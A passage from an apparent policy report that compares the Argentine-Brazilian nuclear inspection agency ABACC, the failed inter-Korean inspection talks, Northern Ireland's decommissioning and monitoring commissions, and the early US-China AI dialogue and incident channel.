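Two disputes show that outsiders' confidence had limits. In early 2004 Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, at its new enrichment plant in Resende. Brazil had put panels around them and said it was protecting its design from industrial spies. Critics replied that the panels might hide where the technology came from, or pipes that would let operators enrich uranium further than they declared.

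Inspectors can learn a lot without seeing the centrifuges. They can measure the uranium that enters and leaves the plant, wipe surfaces for microscopic particles whose composition shows how enriched the uranium is, and arrive unannounced. But a clear view would help them estimate the plant's capacity and notice unexpected piping. Under a compromise the two sides reached late that year, inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

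Both sides could cite the four-party agreement, which requires the IAEA to respect technological secrets but also entitles it to make its own observations. Brazil's panels also blocked the view of ABACC's inspectors, and the IAEA did not accept their work as a substitute for its own access. ABACC was still useful because the two agencies could apply one inspection plan to the plant. Marzo and colleagues report that the agencies' joint approach to enrichment plants includes unannounced visits and particle sampling. In 2024, 15 of ABACC's 17 unannounced inspections were in Brazil.

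The current argument is about fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil's navy is developing. The 1991 bilateral agreement treats propulsion as a peaceful use, and Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows "special procedures" for material used in a submarine. Brazil must notify the IAEA through ABACC and promise not to use the material in weapons. It then makes an arrangement with the IAEA about timing, procedures and reporting. The arrangement must not require the IAEA's approval of the activity or give the agency classified knowledge of it. Normal safeguards apply again when the fuel returns to ordinary use.

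Brazil opened formal talks with the IAEA in 2022 about special procedures for its submarine fuel. The hardest question is when the procedures should begin. If they start as soon as uranium leaves the enrichment plant, inspectors could lose track of it during fuel production, when it is easiest to divert. If they start only when the fuel is in the reactor, the gap in monitoring is much smaller, but the navy may have to reveal more about its fuel. Böhlke's book, based on a thesis for Brazil's foreign ministry, tries to anticipate the political and legal problems of such a deal. Other countries are watching closely because Australia also plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and will need its own arrangement.

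ABACC's role in this is awkward. It passes on communications under Article 13, but the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA. ABACC already inspects facilities linked to the navy's propulsion programme. In 2024 its two most senior officials attended the launch of a Brazilian submarine, and one or both attended other naval ceremonies and lectured on submarine safeguards. These contacts show little distance between ABACC and the navy, though they don't prove that ABACC is biased, and it needs the navy's cooperation.

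### Where the trust came from

ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes the agency's reputation to steady political commitment, support from both countries and its own independence. The agency has an obvious interest in that account, which also doesn't explain why two rivals let each other inspect their nuclear facilities. There are four common explanations for that.

The first is that Brazilian and Argentine scientists and presidents had been visiting each other for years. In 1973 a Brazilian engineer toured Argentina's Atucha power station, and a delegation from Brazil's war college followed in 1974. That year Brazil's National Security Council thought nuclear cooperation would reduce mistrust and calm other countries, according to the Wilson Center. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap 2021) finds significant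 progress in technical cooperation during a decade usually remembered for bad relations. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation, told Dunlap in 2014 that trust began among engineers and later reached political leaders.

These contacts helped, but both countries were working towards secret enrichment during the same years. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a 1974 memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the countries settled other issues, including their dispute over dams on the Paraná river. They settled it in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina in its war with Britain over the Falklands, or Malvinas, and the Brazilian and Argentine armed forces began to worry less about each other. The presidents' visits to the once-secret enrichment plants, at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and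 Iperó in 1988, came after all this, so they seem to have resulted from trust as much as they built it.

The second explanation is the return of democracy, which probably made inspections possible but did not bring them quickly. Argentina's military government fell in 1983, and Brazil's handed over power in 1985. In May 1985 Argentina's elected government proposed a bilateral system of nuclear control. The timing is good evidence that civilians were more willing to open the plants to inspection. But military presidents had signed the 1980 agreement, and resistance from the armed forces kept Brazil's first civilian president, José Sarney, from completing a deal.

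The two congresses approved the agreement in 1991, when the presidents already trusted each other, so legislative approval cannot explain that trust. Approval gave the agreement the force of law, which may have helped ABACC survive many changes of government. But the US Senate also approved the INF Treaty and New START, so a parliament's consent does not guarantee that a system will last.

The fourth explanation, for which Bandarra's archival evidence is strongest, is that the two countries shared an interest in resisting outside pressure. West Germany, which was about to sell reactors to Brazil, proposed a South American inspection organisation in 1974, but Brazil was not interested. In 1977 a US congressman, Paul Findley, suggested that the two countries inspect each other. Argentina liked the idea, but Brazil dismissed it as the view of a private citizen. Unlike Findley's proposal, Argentina's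 1985 proposal would have made the new system independent of the IAEA, but it had much the same purpose of reassuring the world without requiring either country to join the NPT.

This explains why they wanted a joint agency and kept it bilateral, but not why either believed the other's accounts. That trust probably owed more to the end of their territorial and military quarrels. It is also easy to exaggerate what ABACC achieved. Collor closed the test site ten months before the agency existed, so its first task was to confirm a decision both governments had already made. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

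### What people near the plants can read

ABACC's founding agreement requires it to produce a yearly report, according to its *2012 Annual Report* (2016). The reports appear in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and contain far more information than New START's commission ever published. A resident of Angra dos Reis could learn from the 2024 edition that inspectors had watched workers move used fuel at the nearby power station.

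The resident could not learn how any particular plant had done, because the report gives results by country and by type of facility. The IAEA may publish summaries only if its board decides to and the countries concerned agree. The report lists 4,655 "significant quantities" of nuclear material in the two countries. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. But much of the material is in used fuel or low-grade uranium, and would need difficult processing before it could be used in a bomb.

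ABACC checks whether uranium is missing, but people who live near a reactor probably worry more about leaks, accidents and waste, which national safety regulators handle. The report's long list of outside activities for 2024 includes visits from diplomats, a lecture to university students and a stand at a nuclear conference, but no meeting with residents. Dunlap writes that the agency is largely unknown even in Argentina and Brazil. Trust in ABACC therefore comes mainly from governments and specialists, and there is little sign that the public has formed an opinion of it.

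### Thirteen meetings at Panmunjom

The two Koreas tried to agree on inspections in the same period, under much harder conditions. They had signed no peace treaty after the war of 1950–53. The United States kept tens of thousands of troops in South Korea and, until 1991, nuclear weapons. North Korea had built a reactor and a large plant at Yongbyon that could extract plutonium from used fuel.

Relations between the two Koreas improved suddenly at the end of 1991. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the South, and in December its president, Roh Tae-woo, announced that none were left. Washington and Seoul also cancelled their large annual military exercise, Team Spirit, for 1992. On 20 January the two Korean premiers signed a joint declaration on denuclearisation, which took effect on 19 February. Both sides promised not to make, possess or host nuclear weapons and not to have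 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. These terms were stricter than those between Argentina and Brazil, which both kept their enrichment plants.

The declaration included much less about how to verify these promises. Each side could choose sites to inspect in the other's territory, but the host had to agree to each one. Negotiators left the inspection procedures, the central problem of any inspection system, to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission that could act only by consensus.

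The commission first met on 19 March at Panmunjom, the truce village in the demilitarised zone between the two countries. Each side sent seven members, and meetings alternated between buildings on the northern and southern sides. The commission was supposed to design a whole inspection system, an unusually large task for a consultative body. The two governments aimed to finish the rules in about two months and start inspecting within another 20 days.

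The two Koreas soon disagreed about what reciprocity meant. South Korea wanted each side to inspect the same number of sites. North Korea wanted each side to remove the other's suspicions, and since its main suspicion was about American weapons, it asked to inspect all the US bases in the South in return for opening Yongbyon. Inspecting only a few bases would prove little, because aircraft can move bombs between them. But the northern plan would have opened the South's defences to its enemy in exchange for inspections of one nuclear complex.

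The two Koreas also argued over inspecting military bases. The South insisted that no site should be off limits, because the North could hide a laboratory or a bomb on an army base. The North replied that only the American bases had ever held nuclear weapons, so its own were irrelevant.

The South also wanted special inspections that the host could not refuse, with 24 hours' notice. Without them, the North could choose what inspectors saw and clear a building before they arrived. The North correctly replied that the declaration required both sides to agree on every site, a requirement that shows how much the negotiators had conceded when they wrote it.

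The commission had no neutral member or outside agency to suggest a compromise, and the IAEA's inspections made one less likely. They began at Yongbyon in May 1992 under an agreement that North Korea had signed separately, so Pyongyang could claim that it was already open to inspection. But the IAEA's samples soon suggested that the North had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. Seoul then saw more need to send its own inspectors, whom Pyongyang probably now considered a greater threat.

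In October, Washington and Seoul said they would prepare to hold Team Spirit again in 1993 unless the inspection talks made progress. They meant this as pressure, but it gave the North a reason to leave. The commission held its thirteenth meeting in December, and the North broke off the talks in January. In March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced it would withdraw from the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, but the commission never resumed its work. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

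### Comparing the two

Argentine and Brazilian specialists had been visiting each other's plants for years, and they drafted the accounting system before their presidents created an agency to run it. The two Koreas signed a sweeping promise first, then tried to write the inspection rules in two months, with officials who had almost no experience of working together. Each side could then accuse the other of breaking the promise before either had inspected anything.

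The risks of inspection were also very different. An Argentine inspector at a Brazilian fuel factory might learn a commercial secret, and Brazil took even that risk seriously, as its panels show. In Korea, an inspector from Pyongyang might learn how to attack the Southern air base he was visiting. ABACC covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and has never needed access to every military base in the two countries. A treaty that relied on inspecting military bases would have been harder to negotiate in South America too.

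Motives may have mattered most. Argentina and Brazil both wanted to be free of suspicion on terms they had helped write, and each needed the other to achieve this. The Koreas had no such shared goal. The United States was the South's protector and the North's main enemy, so outside pressure divided them. By 1992 the North had also received the most visible benefits it could expect from the declaration, and the evidence about its plutonium suggests that it had something to hide. Brazil and Argentina, by contrast, had revealed their enrichment plants before they agreed to inspections.

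Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian fellow director at ABACC, Orpet Peixoto, told Dunlap that three conditions had been necessary: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept strict inspections. The two Koreas lacked all or nearly all of these. This is weak evidence that rivals should build technical trust before creating an agency, because the officials derived their list from the one case that worked, and the third condition amounts to little more than the claim that inspections succeed when governments want them. The two officials disagreed about whether anyone could copy the model. One thought parts of it might work even in the Middle East, while the other doubted that it would succeed outside Brazil and Argentina.

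The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. The Koreas had a worse history, higher stakes, a foreign army present, a party that was probably cheating, and a weaker joint body. A secretariat might have kept the Korean talks going longer, or the North might have refused to admit its inspectors. It is also unclear how ABACC would have coped if Argentina had been hiding plutonium in 1992. South Korea's nuclear control institute has had a cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006, covering training visits and measurement methods. Dunlap doubts that an agency like ABACC could work between the Koreas now that only the North has nuclear weapons.

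## Northern Ireland: two treaty bodies that monitored paramilitary groups

Like Argentina and Brazil, the British and Irish governments created joint monitoring bodies by bilateral agreement. ABACC inspects the nuclear plants of the two countries that created it, but the British-Irish bodies mainly monitored illegal armed groups in Northern Ireland, which had signed neither agreement. The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD), founded in 1997, verified that these groups were giving up their weapons. The Independent Monitoring Commission (IMC), which began work in 2004, reported on whether they were still killing, robbing and recruiting. The people affected lived on the same streets as the armed groups and voted for the politicians who had to act on the reports.

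About 3,500 people died in the Troubles, the conflict that began in the late 1960s. Unionists, most of them Protestant, wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. The largest armed group was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had close ties to the political party Sinn Féin. The main loyalist groups, on the unionist side, were the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF) and the Ulster Defence Association (UDA). The Belfast Agreement of April 1998 provided for an elected Assembly and an Executive in which unionists and nationalists would share power. But many unionists would not govern with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept its weapons, so Northern Ireland's government came to depend on whether people believed the IRA had disarmed.

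### A commission to verify disarmament

In January 1996 an international panel advised the two governments to have an independent commission oversee "decommissioning", the local term for destroying weapons or making them permanently unusable. The panel wanted a commission "acceptable to all parties", according to the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning's *Initial Report*. The governments signed the founding agreement in Belfast on 26 August 1997. Ulster University's CAIN archive on the conflict has the text, *Agreement on Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1997). The commission would propose schemes for disarmament, watch the groups carry them out, count the weapons and report to both governments.

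The governments chose only foreigners as members, although the agreement did not require it. General John de Chastelain, a Canadian, served with Brigadier Tauno Nieminen of Finland and an American diplomat, Donald Johnson, whom Andrew Sens later replaced. The IRA would not have accepted a British general, and many unionists would have distrusted an Irish one. The commission had offices in Belfast and Dublin, and the agreement let each government grant it legal immunities. Under British and Irish law, people who handed over weapons could not be prosecuted for having them, and the police could not use the weapons as evidence.

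Article 8 forbade the commission's members and staff to disclose what they learned unless the commission authorised it, so the commission could in principle have published a list of the weapons. But it had no power to search for them and therefore needed the armed groups' cooperation, and the IRA insisted on secrecy about quantities and methods.

### The IRA's four acts of disarmament

The IRA and the commission took until August 2001 to agree on a method. That October the commission witnessed the first act of decommissioning. In its report, which The Irish Times printed as *Commission report in full*, the commission called the event "significant" and confirmed that the IRA had put arms, ammunition and explosives "completely beyond use", but gave no quantities. This was still enough for David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, to return as First Minister within weeks. A second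 act followed in April 2002, but the British government suspended the Assembly that October after allegations that the IRA had been spying there.

The third act of decommissioning, on 21 October 2003, shows the harm the secrecy did. The governments had planned a day of matching announcements that would end with Trimble agreeing to share power again. De Chastelain told reporters that the IRA had put more weapons beyond use than in the previous act, including automatic weapons and explosives, but he could not give amounts or describe the method. Trimble halted the sequence that afternoon because he thought unionists needed more information. At the election a month later, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the Belfast Agreement, overtook his party.

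The DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, wanted photographs of the decommissioning. Under the two governments' plan, published in December 2004, the commission would have had pictures taken, shown them to the parties and released them when the new Executive took office. The IRA agreed to have clergymen as witnesses but refused the photographs, which it considered a humiliation, and the plan collapsed. Paisley had made that objection easier to argue the month before, when he said in a speech that the IRA should be humiliated and wear sackcloth and ashes. After that speech, a photograph that could have served as evidence would also have looked like a surrender.

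In July 2005 the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign and said it had invited a Protestant and a Catholic witness to watch it disarm. The witnesses were the Reverend Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Father Alec Reid, who had spent years carrying messages between republicans and other politicians. On 26 September the commission reported that it believed the IRA had given up its whole arsenal. It had found its inventory consistent with secret estimates from British and Irish security forces. The two clergymen, who had watched the process for days, said they had no doubt that the weapons were gone.

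Paisley was unconvinced. He complained that there were still no photographs and no inventory, and that the IRA had approved the witnesses. The last objection had some merit, since the IRA had invited them. A few weeks later, Reid further damaged his standing with unionists by comparing their past treatment of Catholics to the Nazis' treatment of the Jews. He apologised, but many of the people he most needed to convince now had a reason to dismiss him.

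The witnesses were still useful because they could say plainly what they had seen and, as local figures, would have to live with the consequences if they were wrong. But they weren't weapons experts, and neither could know whether the IRA had hidden an arms dump from them. Only the comparison with the intelligence estimates, which the public could not see, addressed that problem.

### Four members and a fixed timetable

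The IMC grew out of a different dispute among politicians, over whether paramilitary crime broke a ceasefire. By 2003 the IRA had largely stopped attacking soldiers and police officers, but it and the loyalist groups were still shooting people, smuggling and robbing.

The Irish Statute Book's *Agreement between the Government of Ireland and the Government of the United* (2003) contains the treaty, which the two governments signed on 25 November 2003. It gave the commission four members. Britain appointed two, one of whom had to come from Northern Ireland. Ireland appointed one, and the two governments jointly appointed a fourth whom the United States had nominated. They chose:

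- Lord Alderdice, a psychiatrist, former speaker of the Assembly and former leader of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist;
- John Grieve, former head of London's anti-terrorist police;
- Joe Brosnan, a former senior official in Ireland's Department of Justice;
- Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA.

All four served until the commission closed in March 2011. They had no chair, and later thought this was the right choice because nobody could accuse a British or Irish, unionist or nationalist chairman of dominating them. Like ABACC's four commissioners, they could have split evenly, but they never issued a minority report.

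The treaty gave the commission three tasks. Under Article 4 it would monitor the armed groups' activities and assess whether their leaders were directing or preventing them. Under Article 5 it would check that Britain was reducing its military presence as promised. Under Article 6, parties in the Assembly could ask it to examine a claim that another party or a minister was not committed to peaceful and democratic means, though no party ever did.

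Under Article 5, the commission also monitored Britain, one of the two states that had created it. Britain decided when this work began, because it first had to be satisfied with the groups' commitments to end their activity. After the IRA's announcement of July 2005, Britain started a two-year programme to reduce its military presence. The commission had counted just over 14,100 British troops in 24 bases in July 2004. By the end of the programme there were 4,275 in 13 bases, below the agreed ceiling of 5,000 troops. The army let the commission publish maps of its bases and watchtowers. This was useful evidence of the commission's independence, although nearby residents could already see whether a watchtower had been removed.

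The main difference from the IICD was that the governments had to publish the IMC's reports. Neither the governments nor the commission could postpone the regular reports on armed groups, which were due every six months. CAIN's *Reports by the Independent Monitoring Commission (IMC)* lists 26 reports: fourteen regular and six extra ones on armed groups, five on Britain's military presence and a final one on lessons learned. Unlike the US presidents' reports on Soviet violations, these came from a joint body.

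### How the commission reached a finding

In its final report, the Independent Monitoring Commission (2011) describes how it worked. Suppose masked men shoot a teenager in the legs in a loyalist district of Belfast. The police tell the commission which group they suspect. The members then compare this with accounts from other people, who might include the victim's family, a local clergyman, a journalist or a former prisoner. To decide whether the gunmen acted on their own or on orders, they consider how close the men's ties to the group are and how much authority its leaders leave to local commanders. Finally, they choose a word to show how confident they are in their conclusion, with "convinced" stronger than "satisfied", and "satisfied" stronger than "believed".

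The commission published its criteria for attributing such incidents in October 2005. In May that year it had published tests for whether a group was really giving up illegal activity, such as whether it was still recruiting, training or gathering intelligence. A group's leaders could therefore see what they had to do to get a better report.

The commission's members spent about 300 days in joint session and met many hundreds of people. They had a staff of six, and the commission cost about £860,000 a year, which the two governments split equally. Its Belfast office was outside government premises because some informants would have been unwilling to visit the government offices on the Stormont estate. The commission would neither confirm nor deny that it had met any particular person.

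Informants could trust that promise because of the commission's immunities. In June 2005 the defendants in an abduction case discussed in the first report asked a Belfast court for access to the commission's material. The court upheld the immunities. This protected people who might otherwise have risked a beating for talking, but it also meant that the commission could publish an account of a crime without the defendants being able to examine the material behind it.

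The commission got at least one case wrong. Its first report classed the murder of Michael O'Hare as a paramilitary killing. Seven months later, the commission corrected this and apologised.

The commission's language was unusually blunt for an official body. The treaty referred to "punishment beatings", the common name for attacks on people whom an armed group accused of drug dealing or other antisocial behaviour. The commission refused to use the phrase because it implied that the victims had deserved the attacks. To show people elsewhere the scale of the violence in Northern Ireland, the commission calculated in its first report that the same rate across the United Kingdom would have meant 375 murders and 6,300 shooting casualties in a year.

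### Sanctions, and the case against the commission

The commission could also recommend penalties, which the Northern Ireland Office's *Secretary of State's Seventh and Eighth Report* (2013) describes. The Assembly could censure a party, cut its funding or its members' salaries, or exclude it from office, but only with support from both unionists and nationalists. If the commission recommended exclusion and the Assembly's first vote failed, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland could exclude the party. The Irish government had only a right to be consulted.

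The first report, in April 2004, found close links between Sinn Féin and the IRA, and between the small Progressive Unionist Party and the UVF. The Assembly was still suspended, so the commission recommended financial penalties against both parties and said it would have recommended excluding them from office if the Assembly had been sitting. Britain accepted the commission's early recommendations on party funding.

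Sinn Féin rejected the commission from the start. It argued that the Belfast Agreement provided for no such body, and that Britain was using the commission to punish a party with an electoral mandate. It went to court in Belfast in 2004 and lost. In January 2007 it lost a second case, in London, where the judges examined all the commission's reports to date and endorsed its methods. The party still opposed the commission after the IRA's campaign had ended. Raymond McCartney, a Sinn Féin Assembly member, complained in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2011) that the commission had wasted millions of pounds of public money.

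Sinn Féin objected to the IMC but had worked with the IICD for years. The IICD depended on the IRA's consent and kept the IRA's secrets, whereas the IMC needed nobody's consent and published its findings. The IICD's secrecy made it acceptable to republicans but made its findings hard for unionists to believe.

Other critics questioned the IMC's sources. Patrick Murphy, a columnist for the Irish News, a Belfast paper with mainly nationalist readers, accepted that the commission's members had integrity. But he argued in 2008 that they were only repeating what the intelligence services told them, and that intelligence services lie. Máirtín Ó Muilleoir pointed out in The Guardian that the commission's first twelve reports had all matched government policy. The commission reprinted both articles in its final report.

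If the commission's account of its meetings is accurate, Murphy was wrong to say it had no other sources. But because the commission protected its informants, outsiders could not check how much they had contributed. Two of its four members, a former CIA official and a former London police commander, had spent their careers in intelligence and counter-terrorism. They knew how to question a secret report, but republicans could hardly regard them as neutral.

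Another criticism was that the commission was too lenient. In May 2010 two masked men shot Bobby Moffett dead on the Shankill Road, a loyalist area of Belfast. The commission found that the UVF's leadership had approved the killing, as a public warning to anyone who defied the group, but it recommended no sanctions. The Irish News asked how terrible a crime would have to be before a group faced any penalty.

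The International Crisis Group's *Monitoring the Northern Ireland Ceasefires* (2004) raised the question of enforcement as the IMC began work. It compared the IMC's mandate with those of the Kosovo Verification Mission of 1998–99, which it judged unsuccessful, and the much more successful Office of the High Representative in Bosnia. The High Representative could dismiss officials and impose laws, whereas the IMC could only make recommendations, though those that affected a party's finances were harder to ignore than a diplomatic protest.

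### When the two commissions disagreed

In early 2006 the IMC reported intelligence that the IRA had not handed over all its weapons. This was directly relevant to the IICD's finding of the previous September.

The IICD put the allegation to its IRA contact, who assured the commission that the group had kept nothing. Later that week he said that the leadership had questioned each commander and that all of them had confirmed this. In *Independent commission on decommissioning its report in full*, Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens therefore stood by their finding "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". They also noted that none of the intelligence suggested the leadership was abandoning its promises.

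The IRA's denial was weak evidence, since its commanders would have denied hiding weapons whether or not they had hidden any. The IICD's best evidence was still the match between its inventory and the security forces' estimates.

In April the IMC gave an explanation that largely reconciled the two positions. It thought local members had disobeyed orders and kept some weapons, but that the amount was not significant compared with what the IRA had given up. It noted that the leadership's claim to have disarmed covered only weapons "under its control". Most importantly, it saw no sign that the leadership meant to return to violence.

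The public disagreement between two treaty bodies with the same sponsors was awkward, but it gave unionists a reason to take the IMC more seriously, because the IMC had published something that both governments would probably have preferred not to hear. It also moved the argument away from how many weapons remained, since a few hidden guns matter much less if the organisation that owned them has stopped training people to use them.

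### The return of power-sharing

These were the reports with the greatest political importance:

| Date | Main finding |
|---|---|
| April 2004 | The IRA was in a high state of readiness and closely linked to Sinn Féin |
| February 2005 | The IRA had robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast the previous December |
| February 2006 | The IRA might have kept some weapons, but financial penalties on the parties were no longer necessary |
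| October 2006 | The IRA was no longer engaged in terrorism and had disbanded the department that made bombs and bought weapons |
| September 2008 | The IRA's ruling Army Council was no longer operating |

The finding about the bank robbery hurt Sinn Féin most. The commission held senior party figures partly responsible and told the party to decide whether it would follow a democratic path. When the commission's members visited the United States that March, Irish-American politicians were already angry about the murder of Belfast man Robert McCartney, which people associated with the IRA. The commission thought these pressures helped persuade Sinn Féin that it could not succeed politically while the IRA remained active. That is plausible, but the party had other reasons to change, including its growing electoral success on both sides of the border.

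The October 2006 report came out a week before talks at St Andrews in Scotland. Tony Blair gave three broadcast interviews about it and said that the IRA's campaign was over. The talks produced an outline deal, and Sinn Féin agreed to support the police in January 2007. That May, Paisley became First Minister, with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy.

Paisley had rejected the evidence of disarmament less than two years earlier, and it had hardly improved since. There were still no photographs and no published inventory, and the IMC had reported some weapons missing. But the IRA had behaved differently for many months while a separate body checked on it and published the results. Sinn Féin had also accepted the police, and the DUP now had the chance to lead a government and faced a British deadline. The parties reached an agreement without photographs, though photographs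 might have brought one sooner.

The IMC believed that the return of power-sharing would have been "extremely difficult" without its reports. Both governments praised it in similar terms, but they had created it and wanted to show that their policy had worked. It is easier to accept the IMC's more cautious claim that its reporting on the IRA helped prepare the ground for the St Andrews deal and reassure unionists afterwards. The IMC thought it had no direct effect on Britain's military withdrawal.

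### Who believed the reports

The commission says, based on conversations and press coverage, that unionists generally believed what it reported about the IRA from late 2005 onwards. In its final report it regretted not paying for questions in existing opinion polls, which could have shown what people thought of the armed groups and whether they understood how far the army had withdrawn. To show whether the commission's reports changed anyone's mind about disarmament, a poll would have had to ask Protestants and Catholics the same question at least twice, for example in late 2005 and after the report of September 2008.

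The March 2007 election is a rough substitute. The DUP and Sinn Féin, the two parties that would lead any new Executive, together won 64 of the Assembly's 108 seats. DUP voters knew that their party might soon govern with Sinn Féin, so most must at least have tolerated the idea. But a voter might have thought that the IRA still had guns and was unlikely to use them, or might simply have wanted a local government again.

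Some observers publicly changed their minds about the commission. Brian Rowan, a journalist who had long covered the conflict, wrote in the Belfast Telegraph in December 2007 that he and many others had expected it to copy the work of the police and intelligence services. He now thought it had made an important contribution by explaining how armed groups wind down. The Irish News recalled in 2006 that people had called the commission a sop to unionists, but the paper judged that it had been useful.

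The commission's fixed timetable probably contributed a good deal to such changes of opinion. A single favourable report on the IRA would have been easy to dismiss as a political favour, but by October 2006 the commission had produced twelve reports, some of them harsh about the IRA. It had also criticised loyalist groups throughout, although it complained that the press paid more attention to what it said about the IRA, even when loyalists were responsible for more of the violence.

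The victims of the armed groups had the most reason to judge the commission by its results, though it could only report attacks and had no means of preventing them. Paramilitary attacks injured about four people a week in the commission's first year, and about a third as many by its last regular report. The groups still killed 21 people over its seven years, and republicans who rejected the peace process had become a greater threat to the police than in 2004.

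### The closing reports

The loyalist groups disarmed between June 2009 and February 2010, when the legal amnesty for handing over weapons ended. The IMC had already said it could not rule out that the UVF had kept some weapons. Britain and Ireland closed both commissions in 2011 and published their final reports on 4 July.

Owen Paterson, the British minister for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that the last report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (2011) described the disarmament and the lessons the commission had drawn. But the report gave the governments no list of weapons, as 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011) noted, and the First Minister, Peter Robinson of the DUP, condemned the omission. His party had by then shared power with Sinn Féin for four years, so the missing list was no longer a reason to bring down the government. It still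 left historians and victims' families without a full account.

The IMC's report is more useful to anyone designing a similar body, though its members were assessing their own work. They had looked worldwide for a model and found, as one of them put it, "many ingredients but no recipe". They recommend publishing the ground rules early, reporting on a fixed schedule, protecting informants and returning to the same subjects until something changes. They think they could have spent more time with community groups and investigated the armed groups' finances more thoroughly. They suggest that other peace processes might include monitoring from the start, whereas Northern Ireland added the IMC more than five years after the Belfast Agreement.

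The four commissioners stayed together for seven years, which they considered very important. A new treaty can require regular reports and legal immunities, but it cannot guarantee that people with such different backgrounds will get on.

The armed groups outlasted both commissions. In 2017 Britain and Ireland created another treaty body, the Independent Reporting Commission, to promote progress towards ending paramilitary activity. The power-sharing Executive in Belfast nominates commissioners alongside the two governments, so Northern Ireland's elected leaders now have a formal say in who does the monitoring. The new commission was still working in 2025–26, more than twenty years after the IMC's first report.

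## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The two commissions in Northern Ireland had treaties, offices and members with a duty to report. The United States and China have agreed on much less for AI. Their dialogue so far consists of occasional talks between senior officials. They have also promised an incident channel, through which one government could warn or question the other about a dangerous event. The main published basis for both is a few sentences in two official statements from September 2026.

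### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one, which included officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

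Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News (2026) reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

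Each government published its own account of what the presidents then agreed in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the full Chinese text. They differ on several points:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
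| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

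Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a narrow reading of "SI incidents" could exclude an ordinary program that shuts down a hospital. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* paraphrases the White House as applying the new term only to "applicable technologies", which adds to the uncertainty. The officials probably meant the same thing, and neither statement is a treaty. But if a later agreement copied both terms, the two governments could argue about them, as Washington and Moscow argued about "debris" and "osadki" after 1963.

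In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that both presidents had accepted that a person must take part in every military decision involving AI, and that AI must not conduct major operations on its own. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

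The evidence for this military understanding is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included it. Rediff (2026) quoted Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of armies. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asked whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. A single approval at the start could leave a machine to choose hundreds of targets. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

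Trump also told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, but he did not list them. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two governments had set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. That round is best treated as only planned until one of them gives an account of it.

### What is still unpublished

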